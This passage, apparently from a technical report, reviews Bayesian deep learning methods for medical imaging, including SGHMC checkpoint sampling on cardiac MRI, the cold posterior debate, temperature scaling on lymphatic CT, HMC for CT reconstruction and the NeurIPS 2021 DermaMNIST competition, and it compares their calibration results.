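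Zhao and colleagues trained on scans from ACDC, a public collection of MRI films of the beating heart. They split its 100 training patients into 80 for training and 20 for validation, and tested on another 50. They also tested on M&M, which has 320 scans of the same type from six medical centres with scanners from several manufacturers, and on 112 quantitative MRI images from 8 healthy volunteers. Quantitative MRI measures how quickly tissue returns to rest after a magnetic pulse, and its images differ in contrast from the training films much more than the M&M scans do.

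The comparison included a single network, a deep ensemble of 15 networks, Monte Carlo dropout and PHi-Seg. PHi-Seg learns a range of plausible outlines for each image, mainly to represent cases where the correct outline is ambiguous. Every method trained for 1,000 epochs.

### What one step of SGHMC does

SGHMC, which Chen, Fox and Guestrin introduced in 2014, replaces HMC's full gradient with a mini-batch gradient and drops the acceptance test. With weights $w$, momentum $v$ and potential energy $U$ as before, one step is

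$$w' = w + v, \qquad v' = (1-\mu)\,v \;-\; \eta\,\nabla\tilde U(w) \;+\; \sqrt{2\eta\mu T}\;\xi$$

The term $(1-\mu)v$ is the old momentum after friction $\mu$ has removed a fraction of it. The next term pushes the weights towards lower energy, where they fit the data and the prior better. Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla\tilde U$ is the mini-batch gradient, scaled up to the full training set. The last term adds fresh Gaussian noise $\xi$, with variance 1 for each weight. $T$ is the posterior temperature, and $T = 1$ gives the ordinary posterior.

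Friction without noise would let the chain settle at the bottom of a valley. The factor $\sqrt{2\eta\mu T}$ makes the noise replace the energy that friction removes, so that with exact gradients and very small steps the chain samples the posterior. (The paper derives this form by multiplying the momentum by $T$, which would give a different noise term. The result is correct if the step size absorbs $T$ instead.)

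The earlier one-weight model, with three malignant scans and one benign, shows how large each term can be. If it starts at $w = 0$ with $v = 0.5$, and $\mu = \eta = 0.1$ and $T = 1$, the gradient over all four scans is −1. The new momentum is then $0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.14. If the gradient is instead estimated from two scans chosen at random, two malignant scans give −2, and one of each kind gives 0. These outcomes are equally likely, so the gradient term is 0.20 or 0 instead of 0.10. This error has a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with 0.14 for the deliberate noise, and the update does not remove it.

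When $T = 0$, the noise term disappears and the update is exactly stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, a standard training method. The step size becomes the learning rate. Zhao and colleagues could therefore turn a training run into a sampler by adding noise and saving the weights during the run.

### How checkpoints become samples

A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. In ordinary training, the learning rate shrinks towards zero, the weights stop moving, and late checkpoints are nearly identical. Zhao and colleagues kept the learning rate up and raised it sharply twice more during training. They divided the run into three cycles of $C = 333$ epochs. For the first ten epochs of each cycle the learning rate was 0.2, to drive the chain out of its current region. At epoch $t$ of the cycle after that, it was

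$$\eta = 0.02\left(1-\frac{\min(t,\;0.6\,C)}{C}\right)^{0.9}$$

During the first 60% of each cycle, the burn-in, the learning rate fell to about 0.0088 and the sampler added no noise. After that, the learning rate stayed constant and the sampler added noise at every step. It saved a checkpoint only every four epochs, or 1,000 steps, because the weights barely change from one step to the next. Each cycle yielded about 33 checkpoints.

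The final prediction averages the outputs of 30 checkpoints. The single-cycle version takes them all from the last cycle, while the multi-cycle version takes them from all three cycles. Checkpoints had similar weights within a cycle but nearly unrelated weights across cycles.

### Posterior temperature

The temperature changes how strongly the posterior favours weights that fit well:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \bigl(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\bigr)^{1/T}$$

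A temperature below 1 gives a "cold" posterior, which is narrower than the one Bayes' rule prescribes. For the likelihood, $T = 0.1$ has the same effect as copying every training image ten times. In the first section's example, where one set of weights was 2.7 times as probable as another after 100 images, it would be about 21,000 times as probable at $T = 0.1$. As $T$ approaches zero, only the MAP weights remain. (Some papers apply the exponent to the likelihood alone and leave the prior unchanged.)

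In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found that predictions improved when they sampled at temperatures well below $T = 1$, which is known as the cold posterior effect. In theory, predictions should be best at $T = 1$ if the model is right and the sampling is accurate. They sampled a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a method closely related to SGHMC. At $T = 1$ its predictions were worse than those of a single network trained by SGD. Below $T = 0.1$ accuracy and NLL improved greatly, and even at $T = 0.0001$ the averaged predictions were better than the single network's. ECE and the Brier score improved too.

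Wenzel and colleagues tested whether a poor sampler, the most obvious explanation, caused the cold posterior effect. On artificial data drawn from the model's own prior, where $T = 1$ must be best on average, their sampler agreed closely with HMC and showed no cold posterior effect. On CIFAR-10, the best temperature stayed below 1 when they changed the batch size from 32 to 256. The effect also remained when they changed the width of the Gaussian prior.

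In one experiment, Wenzel and colleagues trained on ever smaller subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared the $T = 1$ posterior with a MAP network that had the same prior. With few images, the MAP network's NLL became much worse, while the sampled network's rose only gradually. On a dataset of film reviews, the sampled network's NLL worsened more. They call the results inconclusive but see them as partly implicating the prior, which has the most influence when data are scarce.

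### The dispute over cold posteriors

Izmailov and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with the code from Wenzel and colleagues. When they turned off data augmentation, the cold posterior effect disappeared. Removing batch normalization made little difference. On the film reviews, Wenzel and colleagues had reported the best results at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2, without any augmentation. When Izmailov and colleagues applied full-batch HMC to the reviews, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, although ECE was slightly better at lower temperatures. The disagreement over the reviews may therefore come from the sampler.

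*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) later reproduced the cold posterior effect in other ways, using curation, data augmentation or the prior alone. Curation refers to how benchmark images get their labels. If a collection keeps only images on which several people agree, its labels are more reliable than the likelihood assumes. If three people label an image independently and each is correct with probability $p$, the probability that all three are correct is $p^3$. Setting $T = 1/3$ also cubes the likelihood. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) tested this explanation by adding random errors to the CIFAR-10 labels. The effect remained with a little noise, but more noise removed it and eventually reversed it.

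If this explanation is right, medical datasets should need less cooling when one doctor labels every scan and nobody removes the ambiguous cases. A dataset of only the cases a panel agreed on would be more like CIFAR-10.

A wrong likelihood remains a leading possible explanation for the cold posterior effect. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) reports that the effect nearly vanishes without data augmentation in all the examples from Wenzel and colleagues. But in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021), Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues built several models that include augmentation in a proper likelihood. The effect persisted, so they conclude that incorrect likelihoods cannot be the whole explanation. The thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues more generally that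 the effect can occur only if the $T = 1$ posterior underfits the data.

The effect of cooling also depends on the approximation method. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) tested temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$ on three standard image datasets without augmentation. Cooling markedly improved variational inference but hardly changed ensembles whose members repel one another in weight space. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a heavier-tailed one made almost no difference. The study did not include MCMC, but it shows that approximate methods can benefit from cooling even without augmentation. Cheng and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the method first and then tune the temperature on validation data.

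### How much is an augmented scan worth?

Medical networks make the dispute practical, because few people would train on 80 patients without augmentation. Sun's classifier raised the concern that counting each altered copy as a new patient makes the posterior too narrow. Cold posteriors address the opposite error, which arises when training draws a new random version of an image each time. Over a long run, an image with $K$ possible versions $x_1, \dots, x_K$ then contributes their average log-likelihood:

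$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(y \mid x_k, w)$$

Averaging the log-likelihood over an image's $K$ augmented versions counts the image only once. If every version were as informative as a new patient, the sum should replace the average, which corresponds to $T = 1/K$ for the likelihood. If the versions added no information, $T = 1$ would be right. The right temperature should lie between these values, because a rotated heart image adds some information, but less than an image from a new patient. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) models the correlation between versions and proves that tempering approximates the correct posterior, and matches it exactly in simplified settings.

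No formula gives the right temperature for a real set of scans, so researchers have to tune it on held-out patients. This weakens the comparison with a single network, because choosing the temperature by validation NLL already partly recalibrates the predictions, much as temperature scaling recalibrates a trained network. A fair comparison would also use the validation patients to recalibrate the single network.

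### The temperature sweep on heart scans

Zhao and colleagues tried temperatures of 0, 0.000001, 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001, with and without augmentation. Without augmentation, NLL on the validation patients improved steadily as the temperature rose. With augmentation, temperature had much less effect on NLL. In both cases, segmentation became less accurate at the higher temperatures. They chose $T = 0.00001$, which gave the best accuracy and good calibration on the 20 validation patients, and used it for all the tests.

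The pattern without augmentation agrees with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that cooling is needed mostly because of augmentation. But the sweep stopped at $T = 0.001$, so it doesn't show where calibration would have been best, and it didn't include the standard posterior at $T = 1$.

These temperatures also look colder than they are. For each image, the energy contains a cross-entropy loss averaged over the voxels and a second loss based on the overlap between the predicted and true regions. A likelihood with one factor per voxel would instead sum the cross-entropy over all 65,536 voxels of a 256 × 256 slice, so averaging makes this term 65,536 times weaker. Dividing by $T = 0.00001$ then makes it 100,000 times stronger. Relative to the voxel-by-voxel likelihood, the temperature is about $65{,}536/100{,}000 = 0.66$, only slightly colder than 1.

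The voxel-by-voxel likelihood isn't correct either, because it treats neighbouring voxels as independent evidence, and the overlap loss isn't the logarithm of a probability. The temperature of 0.00001 therefore can't be compared with those in the CIFAR-10 experiments, and $T = 1$ has no special status under this energy. At $T = 1$ the posterior would probably be so wide that most networks sampled from it would segment badly.

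### Calibration and accuracy

The table gives ECE in per cent and NLL per voxel. "ACDC" refers to the 50 test patients from the same collection as the training scans.

| Method | ECE, ACDC | ECE, M&M | ECE, quantitative | NLL, ACDC | NLL, M&M | NLL, quantitative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.45 | 6.49 | 29.66 | 0.095 | 0.120 | 0.760 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 5.09 | 6.19 | 22.79 | 0.081 | 0.107 | 0.420 |
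| PHi-Seg | 4.55 | 5.55 | 14.87 | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.282 |
| Deep ensemble of 15 | 3.49 | 4.49 | 20.67 | 0.056 | 0.075 | 0.286 |
| Checkpoints, no added noise | 3.68 | 4.81 | 19.92 | 0.054 | 0.077 | 0.269 |
| SGHMC, one cycle | 3.54 | 4.75 | 20.11 | 0.052 | 0.074 | 0.261 |
| SGHMC, three cycles | 3.29 | 4.38 | 19.81 | 0.049 | 0.069 | 0.252 |

On the ACDC patients, multi-cycle SGHMC reduced the single network's ECE from 5.45% to 3.29%. If the spread given in the paper is the standard deviation over the 50 patients, this difference is more than seven standard errors, even without pairing the patients. The advantage over the deep ensemble is only 0.20 points, with an unpaired standard error of 0.24. Comparing the two methods patient by patient might reveal a small real difference, but the published averages don't establish one. Their Brier scores were nearly equal, at 2.19% and 2.20%. The NLL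 difference is somewhat clearer, at nearly two standard errors.

The sampler improved calibration without reducing accuracy, as measured by the Dice score. This score is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas.

| Method | ACDC: left ventricle | ACDC: muscle | ACDC: right ventricle | Quantitative: left ventricle | Quantitative: muscle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
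| Single network | 92.8% | 87.0% | 90.1% | 74.2% | 63.9% |
| PHi-Seg | 93.6% | 87.8% | 88.5% | 87.1% | 74.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 93.8% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 82.3% | 70.3% |
| SGHMC, three cycles | 93.9% | 88.0% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 76.2% |

SGHMC and the ensemble were equally accurate on both ACDC and M&M. On M&M, all three of their Dice scores agreed to within 0.2 points. Compared with the single network, ECE improved much more than accuracy changed, so the improvement reflects better-calibrated probabilities.

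On quantitative MRI, SGHMC had the highest Dice scores, but every method was badly calibrated. SGHMC's ECE was 19.81%, about six times its value on ACDC. PHi-Seg had a lower ECE of 14.87% but a worse NLL than SGHMC. These figures are also very uncertain because the 112 images come from 8 people, 14 each. With the illustrative within-person correlation of 0.5 used earlier, they carry as much information as about 15 independent images. The ECE difference between SGHMC and the ensemble is less than 1 point, and its standard error would then be about 6.5 points. Even PHi-Seg's 5-point lead over SGHMC could be due to chance.

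### Detecting failed segmentations

Zhao and colleagues combined the voxel uncertainties into one confidence score per image, because doctors would rather know which images to check than inspect a probability for every voxel. The score estimates the segmentation's Dice score by counting uncertain voxels inside the predicted outline as probable false positives and those outside it as probable misses. A segmentation counted as a failure if its true Dice score was below 80% and its outline was more than 2 mm from the correct one on average. The AUC is the probability that a failed segmentation gets a lower confidence score than a successful one.

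| Test set and region | Single network | Deep ensemble | SGHMC, one cycle | SGHMC, three cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, left ventricle | 73.5% | 93.2% | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| ACDC, muscle | 83.4% | 96.4% | 97.3% | 95.5% |
| ACDC, right ventricle | 69.8% | 84.6% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| M&M, left ventricle | 85.7% | 88.4% | 88.3% | 89.3% |
| M&M, muscle | 88.7% | 90.7% | 91.1% | 92.1% |
| M&M, right ventricle | 79.6% | 85.9% | 87.0% | 86.7% |
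| Quantitative, left ventricle | 22.2% | 93.7% | 86.8% | 92.9% |
| Quantitative, muscle | 37.0% | 89.4% | 91.5% | 89.2% |

Multi-cycle SGHMC beats the deep ensemble in four of the eight rows and loses in the other four. The paper emphasizes the 91.5% for heart muscle on quantitative MRI, but that result came from the single-cycle version, which was 7 points behind the ensemble on the left ventricle. The comparison is imperfect because each method has to detect its own failures, and a more accurate method may leave only failures that are harder to detect.

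Both methods detected failures far better than the single network. On quantitative MRI, the single network's AUC was below 50%, so it tended to be more confident when it failed than when it succeeded. PHi-Seg had the lowest ECE on these images but was nearly as bad at detecting failures, with AUCs of 22.0% for the left ventricle and 43.6% for the muscle. A clinic that chose PHi-Seg for its low ECE would therefore get poor warning of failed segmentations.

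### Posterior sampling or checkpoint averaging?

Ordinary SGD without injected noise achieved most of the calibration improvement of multi-cycle SGHMC. On ACDC, SGD checkpoints saved with a learning rate that stays constant late in training lowered ECE from 5.45% to 3.68%, a reduction of 1.77 points. Multi-cycle SGHMC lowered it by 2.16 points, so the SGD checkpoints achieved 82% of its improvement. The share was 80% on M&M and 99% on quantitative MRI.

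Noise accounts for only part of the remaining fifth. If the noise-free checkpoints came from a single cycle, as the order of the comparison suggests, then adding noise accounts for 0.14 points on ACDC and using three cycles for another 0.25. The paper doesn't include a run with three cycles and no noise, which would show whether the noise is needed at all.

At the chosen temperature, the injected noise is very small. In the one-weight example, lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.00001 would reduce the noise's standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.0004. The mini-batch error of 0.10 would then be more than 200 times as large. Real networks have different ratios, but the movement between checkpoints probably comes more from the choice of mini-batches than from the noise that Bayesian sampling requires. Zhao and colleagues report neither $\hat{R}$ nor an effective sample size, so there is no direct evidence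 that the checkpoints resemble draws from the cold posterior.

Zhao and colleagues see the close link between training and sampling as a strength. In their view, the fluctuations of SGD already contain information about uncertainty, which ordinary training discards by keeping only the final weights. They also measured how much each pair of networks disagreed, by computing how little their segmentations overlapped on the voxels that the averaged prediction got wrong. The networks from multi-cycle SGHMC disagreed most, slightly more than the members of the deep ensemble. Those from dropout and PHi-Seg disagreed much less.

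Such disagreement between networks makes averaging them more useful, but it doesn't show that the sampling was accurate. Networks in a deep ensemble also differ greatly in their predictions, although they are trained without MCMC, and raising the temperature increased disagreement while making segmentation worse. The result supports averaging varied networks, whether or not they are accurate samples from the posterior.

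A stronger argument for SGHMC is that it takes less computation to train. At 250 steps per epoch, one run takes about 250,000 steps, while a deep ensemble of 15 networks takes 3.75 million. SGHMC's calibration is still at least as good as the ensemble's on the two cardiac cine MRI datasets. Its predictions are slower, since each scan passes through 30 networks instead of 15. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ensemble members can train in parallel and have different architectures.

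Adjusting the prior is another way to change calibration with little compute. When Zhao and colleagues made weight decay ten times stronger, NLL on the validation patients improved but the Dice score fell considerably. They did not test a temperature-scaled single network, so the 40% reduction in ECE is relative to an uncorrected baseline.

### Checkpoints and temperature scaling on 45 CT volumes

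*Calibration and Uncertainty Visualisation in Medical Image Segmentation* (Reitani, 2026), a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, includes that missing baseline for a different task. It uses 45 full-body CT volumes from one hospital, in which specialists had outlined the lymphatic system. Lymphatic tissue is thin, has little contrast with its surroundings, and fills less than 1% of each volume.

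Reitani compared a single nnU-Net with two kinds of ensemble. The checkpoint ensemble came from one run of 1,200 epochs, divided into three cycles that each started with a high learning rate. It averaged six checkpoints, two from each cycle. The cycles resemble those of the cardiac study, but Reitani injected no noise, so the method was not SGHMC.

The thesis calls its other ensemble a deep ensemble, but the five networks came from five-fold cross-validation, so each trained on a different 32 of the 40 volumes. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) reports that this mislabelling is common in segmentation research. The networks in such an ensemble differ partly because they trained on different patients' scans, so their disagreement doesn't measure the same thing as disagreement between networks trained on the same data.

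Reitani kept 5 volumes for testing in each experiment and repeated each experiment four times with different test volumes. Calibration was measured only in the true or predicted lymphatic tissue and within 15 mm of it, so that the background would not dominate the scores. For the single network and the checkpoint ensemble, Reitani used 8 validation volumes for temperature scaling. For the cross-validation ensemble, Reitani used all 40 volumes, each with predictions from the one network that had not trained on it.

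| Method | ECE before scaling | ECE after | NLL before | NLL after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.061 | 0.027 | 0.342 | 0.201 | 0.068 | 0.059 |
| Cross-validation ensemble | 0.057 | 0.028 | 0.317 | 0.193 | 0.065 | 0.056 |
| Checkpoint ensemble | 0.054 | 0.026 | 0.281 | 0.196 | 0.065 | 0.058 |

Averaging checkpoints lowered the single network's ECE by 11%, while temperature scaling lowered it by 56%. After scaling, the three methods were almost equally well calibrated, and the ensembles kept only a slight advantage in NLL and the Brier score. Reitani judges that this advantage seldom justifies the extra computation.

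Eight held-out patients were enough to fit the temperature, a single number, because each volume contains so many voxels. The single network's fitted temperature varied only slightly between runs, averaging 2.62 with a spread of 0.03. The first section's concern that temperature scaling uses up scarce labels applies more to classification, where 8 patients may provide only 8 labels.

Despite these results, temperature scaling might not have matched SGHMC on the heart scans. Six checkpoints may capture less variety than 30, and all the CT volumes came from the same hospital as the training data. A correction fitted on scans similar to the training data might fail on another type of MRI, where the single cardiac network had an ECE of almost 30%. But for new patients from the same hospital, temperature scaling is a serious alternative to sampling.

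Disagreement between networks could still help doctors find errors. Reitani tested this after calibration by flagging the most uncertain voxels. When flags were based on the entropy of the averaged prediction, which can also be computed for a single network, all three methods had almost the same F1 score, a combined measure of errors found and false alarms (0.437 to 0.444). When the test excluded voxels within 2 mm of the predicted outline, where some uncertainty is unavoidable, flags based on the variance between checkpoints found 47% of the errors, compared with 36% for flags based on the single network's entropy. But the checkpoint ensemble also flagged 6.8% of the correct voxels, compared with 3.9% for the single network, and the F1 scores were almost the same at 0.333 and 0.332.

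## Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small problems: CT reconstruction, MedMNIST and radio galaxies

Zhao and colleagues sampled a large segmentation network using mini-batches and no acceptance test, so it is unclear how closely their checkpoints resemble samples from the posterior. Researchers can avoid both shortcuts when the network is small or there are few images, and have run HMC on networks that each reconstruct one CT image, a small skin-lesion classifier, and a radio galaxy classifier trained on 584 images. HMC did reasonably well on the CT images and the galaxies, but neither study measured the calibration of a diagnosis. The skin-lesion experiment involved diagnoses, but its scores measured only how closely other methods matched HMC.

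### A network that represents one CT image

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and records how much each beam weakens. Software then calculates the attenuation, or how strongly the tissue absorbs X-rays, at every point of the cross-section. More angles give a better image but expose the patient to more radiation, which is a reason to reconstruct images from as few angles as possible.

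With few angles, many images fit the same measurements. Suppose an image has four pixels, with 5 and 1 in the top row and 2 and 4 in the bottom row. Beams along the rows measure 6 and 6, and beams along the columns measure 7 and 5. An image with 4 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 3 in the bottom row gives the same four measurements. A real scan has the same problem on a larger scale. If the detector had 512 positions, 60 angles would give 30,720 measurements for an image of 512 × 512 pixels, or one measurement for about every 8.5 unknown values.

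*UncertaINR* (Vasconcelos, He and colleagues, 2022) represents each image by a small network $f_w(x,y)$, which takes the coordinates of a point and returns the attenuation there. To fit the weights $w$, the software evaluates the network at every pixel, calculates the measurements that image would have produced, and compares them with the real ones. The network learns from a single scan, so it needs no training set of other patients. Vasconcelos and colleagues used only a handful of other images, to choose settings such as the frequency of the waves that encode the coordinates. Too low a frequency blurs the image, and too high a frequency adds false detail.

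The posterior over the weights is

$$p(w \mid S) \propto \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \bigl(S_i - A_i f_w\bigr)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\lVert w\rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda\,\text{TV}(f_w)\Bigr)$$

Here $S_i$ is the $i$-th measurement, $A_i f_w$ is the value the network's image would give for it, and $\sigma$ is the size of the measurement noise. The second term is the usual Gaussian prior on the weights, with standard deviation $\tau$. TV is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the third term favours smooth images. In the four-pixel example, it favours the image with 4, 2, 3 and 3, even if the other image is the true one.

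Each set of weights drawn from this posterior gives a complete image. The average of these images is the reconstruction, and the spread of a pixel's values across them is the uncertainty at that pixel.

### HMC, dropout and ensembles on eight abdominal scans

The main test used abdominal CT images from the Mayo Clinic, three for choosing settings and eight for testing. It used 60 or 120 angles and added artificial noise. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran HMC with the No-U-Turn sampler, which ends each trajectory when it starts to double back. They compared it with Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and ensembles of dropout networks.

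They measured accuracy by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, where higher is better. Their ECE differs from the one for classifiers because a pixel value is a number, not a class. They checked how often intervals of sampled values contained the true pixel value. For example, the central 90% of the sampled values should contain the true value for 90% of pixels. If it did for only 80%, the gap would be 0.10. ECE averages this gap over a series of target percentages. They computed the NLL by treating the uncertainty at each pixel as Gaussian. It can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.

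| Method | SNR, 60 angles | NLL | ECE | SNR, 120 angles | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 27.25 | – | – | 28.81 | – | – |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 27.28 | 6.88 | 0.144 | 28.82 | 6.35 | 0.162 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 27.38 | −3.45 | 0.078 | 28.65 | −3.76 | 0.071 |
| Ensemble of 10 dropout networks | 27.46 | −3.69 | 0.045 | 28.74 | −4.09 | 0.053 |
| HMC | 27.10 | −3.96 | 0.074 | 28.50 | −4.02 | 0.085 |

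HMC was the least accurate of these methods at both settings, but by a margin that would be hard to see. At 60 angles, its error was 4.4% of the size of the image, compared with 4.3% for a single dropout network.

The paper's table only partly supports the abstract's claim that dropout outperformed HMC on calibration. A single dropout network had a slightly worse ECE than HMC at 60 angles, a better ECE at 120, and a worse NLL at both. The ensemble of ten dropout networks had a clearly better ECE than HMC, but its NLL was better at one number of angles and worse at the other. With eight test images, the gaps between HMC and a single dropout network are too small to rank them.

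HMC can do better on NLL than on ECE because ECE pools all the pixels. Intervals that are too wide in smooth tissue and too narrow at organ edges can still give the right coverage overall. NLL penalises both errors, so HMC's good NLL may mean that its uncertainty was higher where its errors were larger.

Ordinary deep ensembles did very badly, which is unusual. Much of their high ECE comes from having only ten networks. Even if the true value were distributed like an eleventh network's prediction, it would fall outside the range of the other ten in 2 cases out of 11. This alone would produce an ECE of about 0.09, well over half of the 0.144 at 60 angles. The rest, and nearly all of the poor NLL, must come from real overconfidence, because the ten networks differed much less from one another than from the truth. Vasconcelos and colleagues don't fully understand why, but they suspect it depends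 on how much detail each network can represent, which the coordinate frequency controls.

The CT study tested variational inference only on artificial brain images and did not report HMC results for them, so variational inference and HMC cannot be compared directly. With five angles, the ECE on the test images was 0.203 for variational inference and 0.083 for dropout. With 20 angles, the values were 0.119 and 0.113. The extra angles made dropout's reconstructions far more accurate but its calibration worse.

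Two other details make the ECE values harder to interpret. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe widening the intervals by a tiny amount, chosen to minimise ECE. This greatly improved calibration, so some of the good results may come from the correction and not from the sampling. They also found that changing HMC's posterior temperature could improve either accuracy or calibration, but not both.

A simpler baseline is also missing. A single network predicts one value per pixel, so it has no ECE, but its typical error on the three validation images could be used to set a fixed-width interval around each prediction. If these intervals were about as well calibrated on average as those from sampling, the case for sampling would depend on whether it identifies the pixels where the reconstruction is wrong.

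Vasconcelos and colleagues also ran HMC directly on the pixel values, without a network, using the same smoothness prior. At 60 angles the SNR fell to 25.10, the ECE rose to 0.102, and the intervals were too wide. The sampler was the same, so the improvement with the network came from how it represents images.

### Uncertainty about pixels and about diagnoses

This study measures calibration for the attenuation at each point in the body, but a radiologist wants to know things like whether a spot on the liver is a tumour. Good calibration on pixels doesn't guarantee good calibration on that question, partly because lesions are small. A lesion ten pixels across covers about 80 of the image's 262,144 pixels, or 0.03%. The intervals could miss the true value at every one of those pixels without visibly changing the ECE.

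A map of the variance at each pixel also leaves out how the pixels vary together. In the four-pixel example, raising one pixel means lowering its neighbours by the same amount. If the pixels of a suspicious spot rise and fall together, the spot may appear in some sampled images and be absent from others, whereas independent variation with the same variances would mostly add grainy noise.

A clinic could carry this uncertainty through to a diagnosis by keeping the sampled images. With $N$ images $f_1, \dots, f_N$ and a classifier that returns a probability of cancer $c(f)$ for an image, the averaged probability is

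$$p(\text{cancer} \mid S) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c(f_n)$$

If the spot is present in 60 of 100 sampled images, and the classifier gives 90% when it is present and 5% when it is absent, averaging over the images gives 56%. This accounts for uncertainty from the limited measurements but not for the classifier's own errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not take this step, so their results concern a different kind of calibration from the one a diagnostic classifier needs. Their dataset is also small in a different way, with few X-ray measurements from one patient rather than few labelled patients.

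### Skin lesions in the NeurIPS 2021 competition

*Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) describes a competition at NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference. The organisers ran HMC on hundreds of TPU devices and invited teams to match its predictions using less computation. The extended track included an HMC-sampled classifier for MedMNIST, a family of medical image sets reduced to a small standard size.

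Delaunoy and Louppe (2022), who placed third in that track, report in *SAE* that the subset was DermaMNIST, which consists of photographs of skin lesions in seven classes. The network had only two convolutional layers. The standard version of DermaMNIST has 10,015 images of 28 × 28 pixels, 7,007 of them for training. This is more than many clinics have, but far fewer than the 40,960 photographs in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

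Teams submitted a probability for every class of every test image. According to the instructions, *Getting Started*, the organisers had replaced the test labels with zeros and did not allow teams to use the real ones. The two scores, agreement with HMC and total variation (TV) distance from it, didn't need labels. Agreement measures how often the predicted classes match HMC's, while TV distance compares the probabilities. A method that copied HMC perfectly would have an agreement of 100% and a distance of 0. Izmailov and colleagues had used the same two measures to compare their chains on CIFAR-10. The TV distance is unrelated to the smoothness prior of the same name for CT images.

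Delaunoy and Louppe started from anchored ensembles, which pull each network's weights towards a different random point, or anchor, drawn from the prior, rather than towards zero as weight decay does. The trained networks then vary roughly as posterior samples would. Their version moves the anchor in small steps and briefly retrains the same network after each one. With a budget of 10,000 epochs, it produced 4,510 networks, compared with 100 for the ordinary method. A Markov chain moves the anchors, but it samples the prior rather than the posterior, so the method does not count as MCMC for this report's question.

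The median results on DermaMNIST, over at least 20 runs, were as follows.

| Budget in epochs | Anchored: agreement | Anchored: TV distance | Sequential: agreement | Sequential: TV distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 82.6% | 0.153 | 83.6% | 0.143 |
| 1,000 | 87.7% | 0.104 | 88.0% | 0.098 |
| 10,000 | 89.7% | 0.089 | 89.3% | 0.086 |

More computation brought both methods closer to HMC, but the two differed little from each other at any compute budget. Their agreement with HMC is also less impressive than it looks, because about two thirds of the lesions in DermaMNIST are ordinary moles. If HMC chose that class for 75% of the test images, a program that always predicted "mole" would agree with it 75% of the time.

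All the winning entries used approximations that covered several separate peaks of the posterior. Delaunoy and Louppe used ten sequences of networks from different random starts for their largest budget. The first-placed team used an early version of IVON, the variational method described in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024). The organisers conclude that researchers shouldn't treat deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative, since the ensembles also represent several peaks. These results are good evidence about how to approximate a posterior, but a clinic would still need to know whether the posterior's own predictions are well calibrated.

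### Why matching HMC does not show good calibration

Suppose HMC classifies 100 images into two classes, with 70% confidence in each prediction, and gets 90 right. A second method always chooses the same class as HMC, with 72% confidence, and a third does so with 90% confidence.

| Method | Agreement with HMC | TV distance from HMC | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 100% | 0.00 | 70% | 90% | 0.20 |
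| Method A | 100% | 0.02 | 72% | 90% | 0.18 |
| Method B | 100% | 0.20 | 90% | 90% | 0.00 |

The competition would rank method A far above method B, although B is the only one whose probabilities match its accuracy.

Similarly, on CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues found that two mini-batch samplers, one of them SGHMC with a cyclical step size, had calibration curves closest to HMC's. But deep ensembles and variational inference were better calibrated than HMC. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) reports that the HMC samples released by Izmailov and colleagues reached 90.7% accuracy with an ECE of 0.059. A method that reproduced those samples exactly would have the same ECE.

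The two scores do limit how different the calibration can be. For any image, the highest probabilities of two methods differ by no more than the TV distance between their predictions. The accuracies of the two methods differ by no more than the share of images on which they disagree. So the gap between average confidence and accuracy can differ from HMC's by at most

$$\text{TV distance} + (1 - \text{agreement})$$

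For the sequential method on DermaMNIST, this is 0.086 + 0.107 = 0.193. If HMC's confidence matched its accuracy on average, the sequential method could still be overconfident or underconfident by up to 19 points. The real difference is probably much smaller, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

Delaunoy and Louppe nevertheless interpret a lower TV distance at similar agreement as a sign of better calibration. This would be reasonable if HMC were known to be well calibrated on these lesions, but they don't report its ECE, NLL or accuracy there. The HMC samples and the DermaMNIST labels are both public, so comparing the averaged predictions with the labels would take very little computation. It would measure HMC's calibration and accuracy on a real diagnostic task. A temperature-scaled network of the same design would be the natural comparison.

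### Radio galaxies: 584 training images

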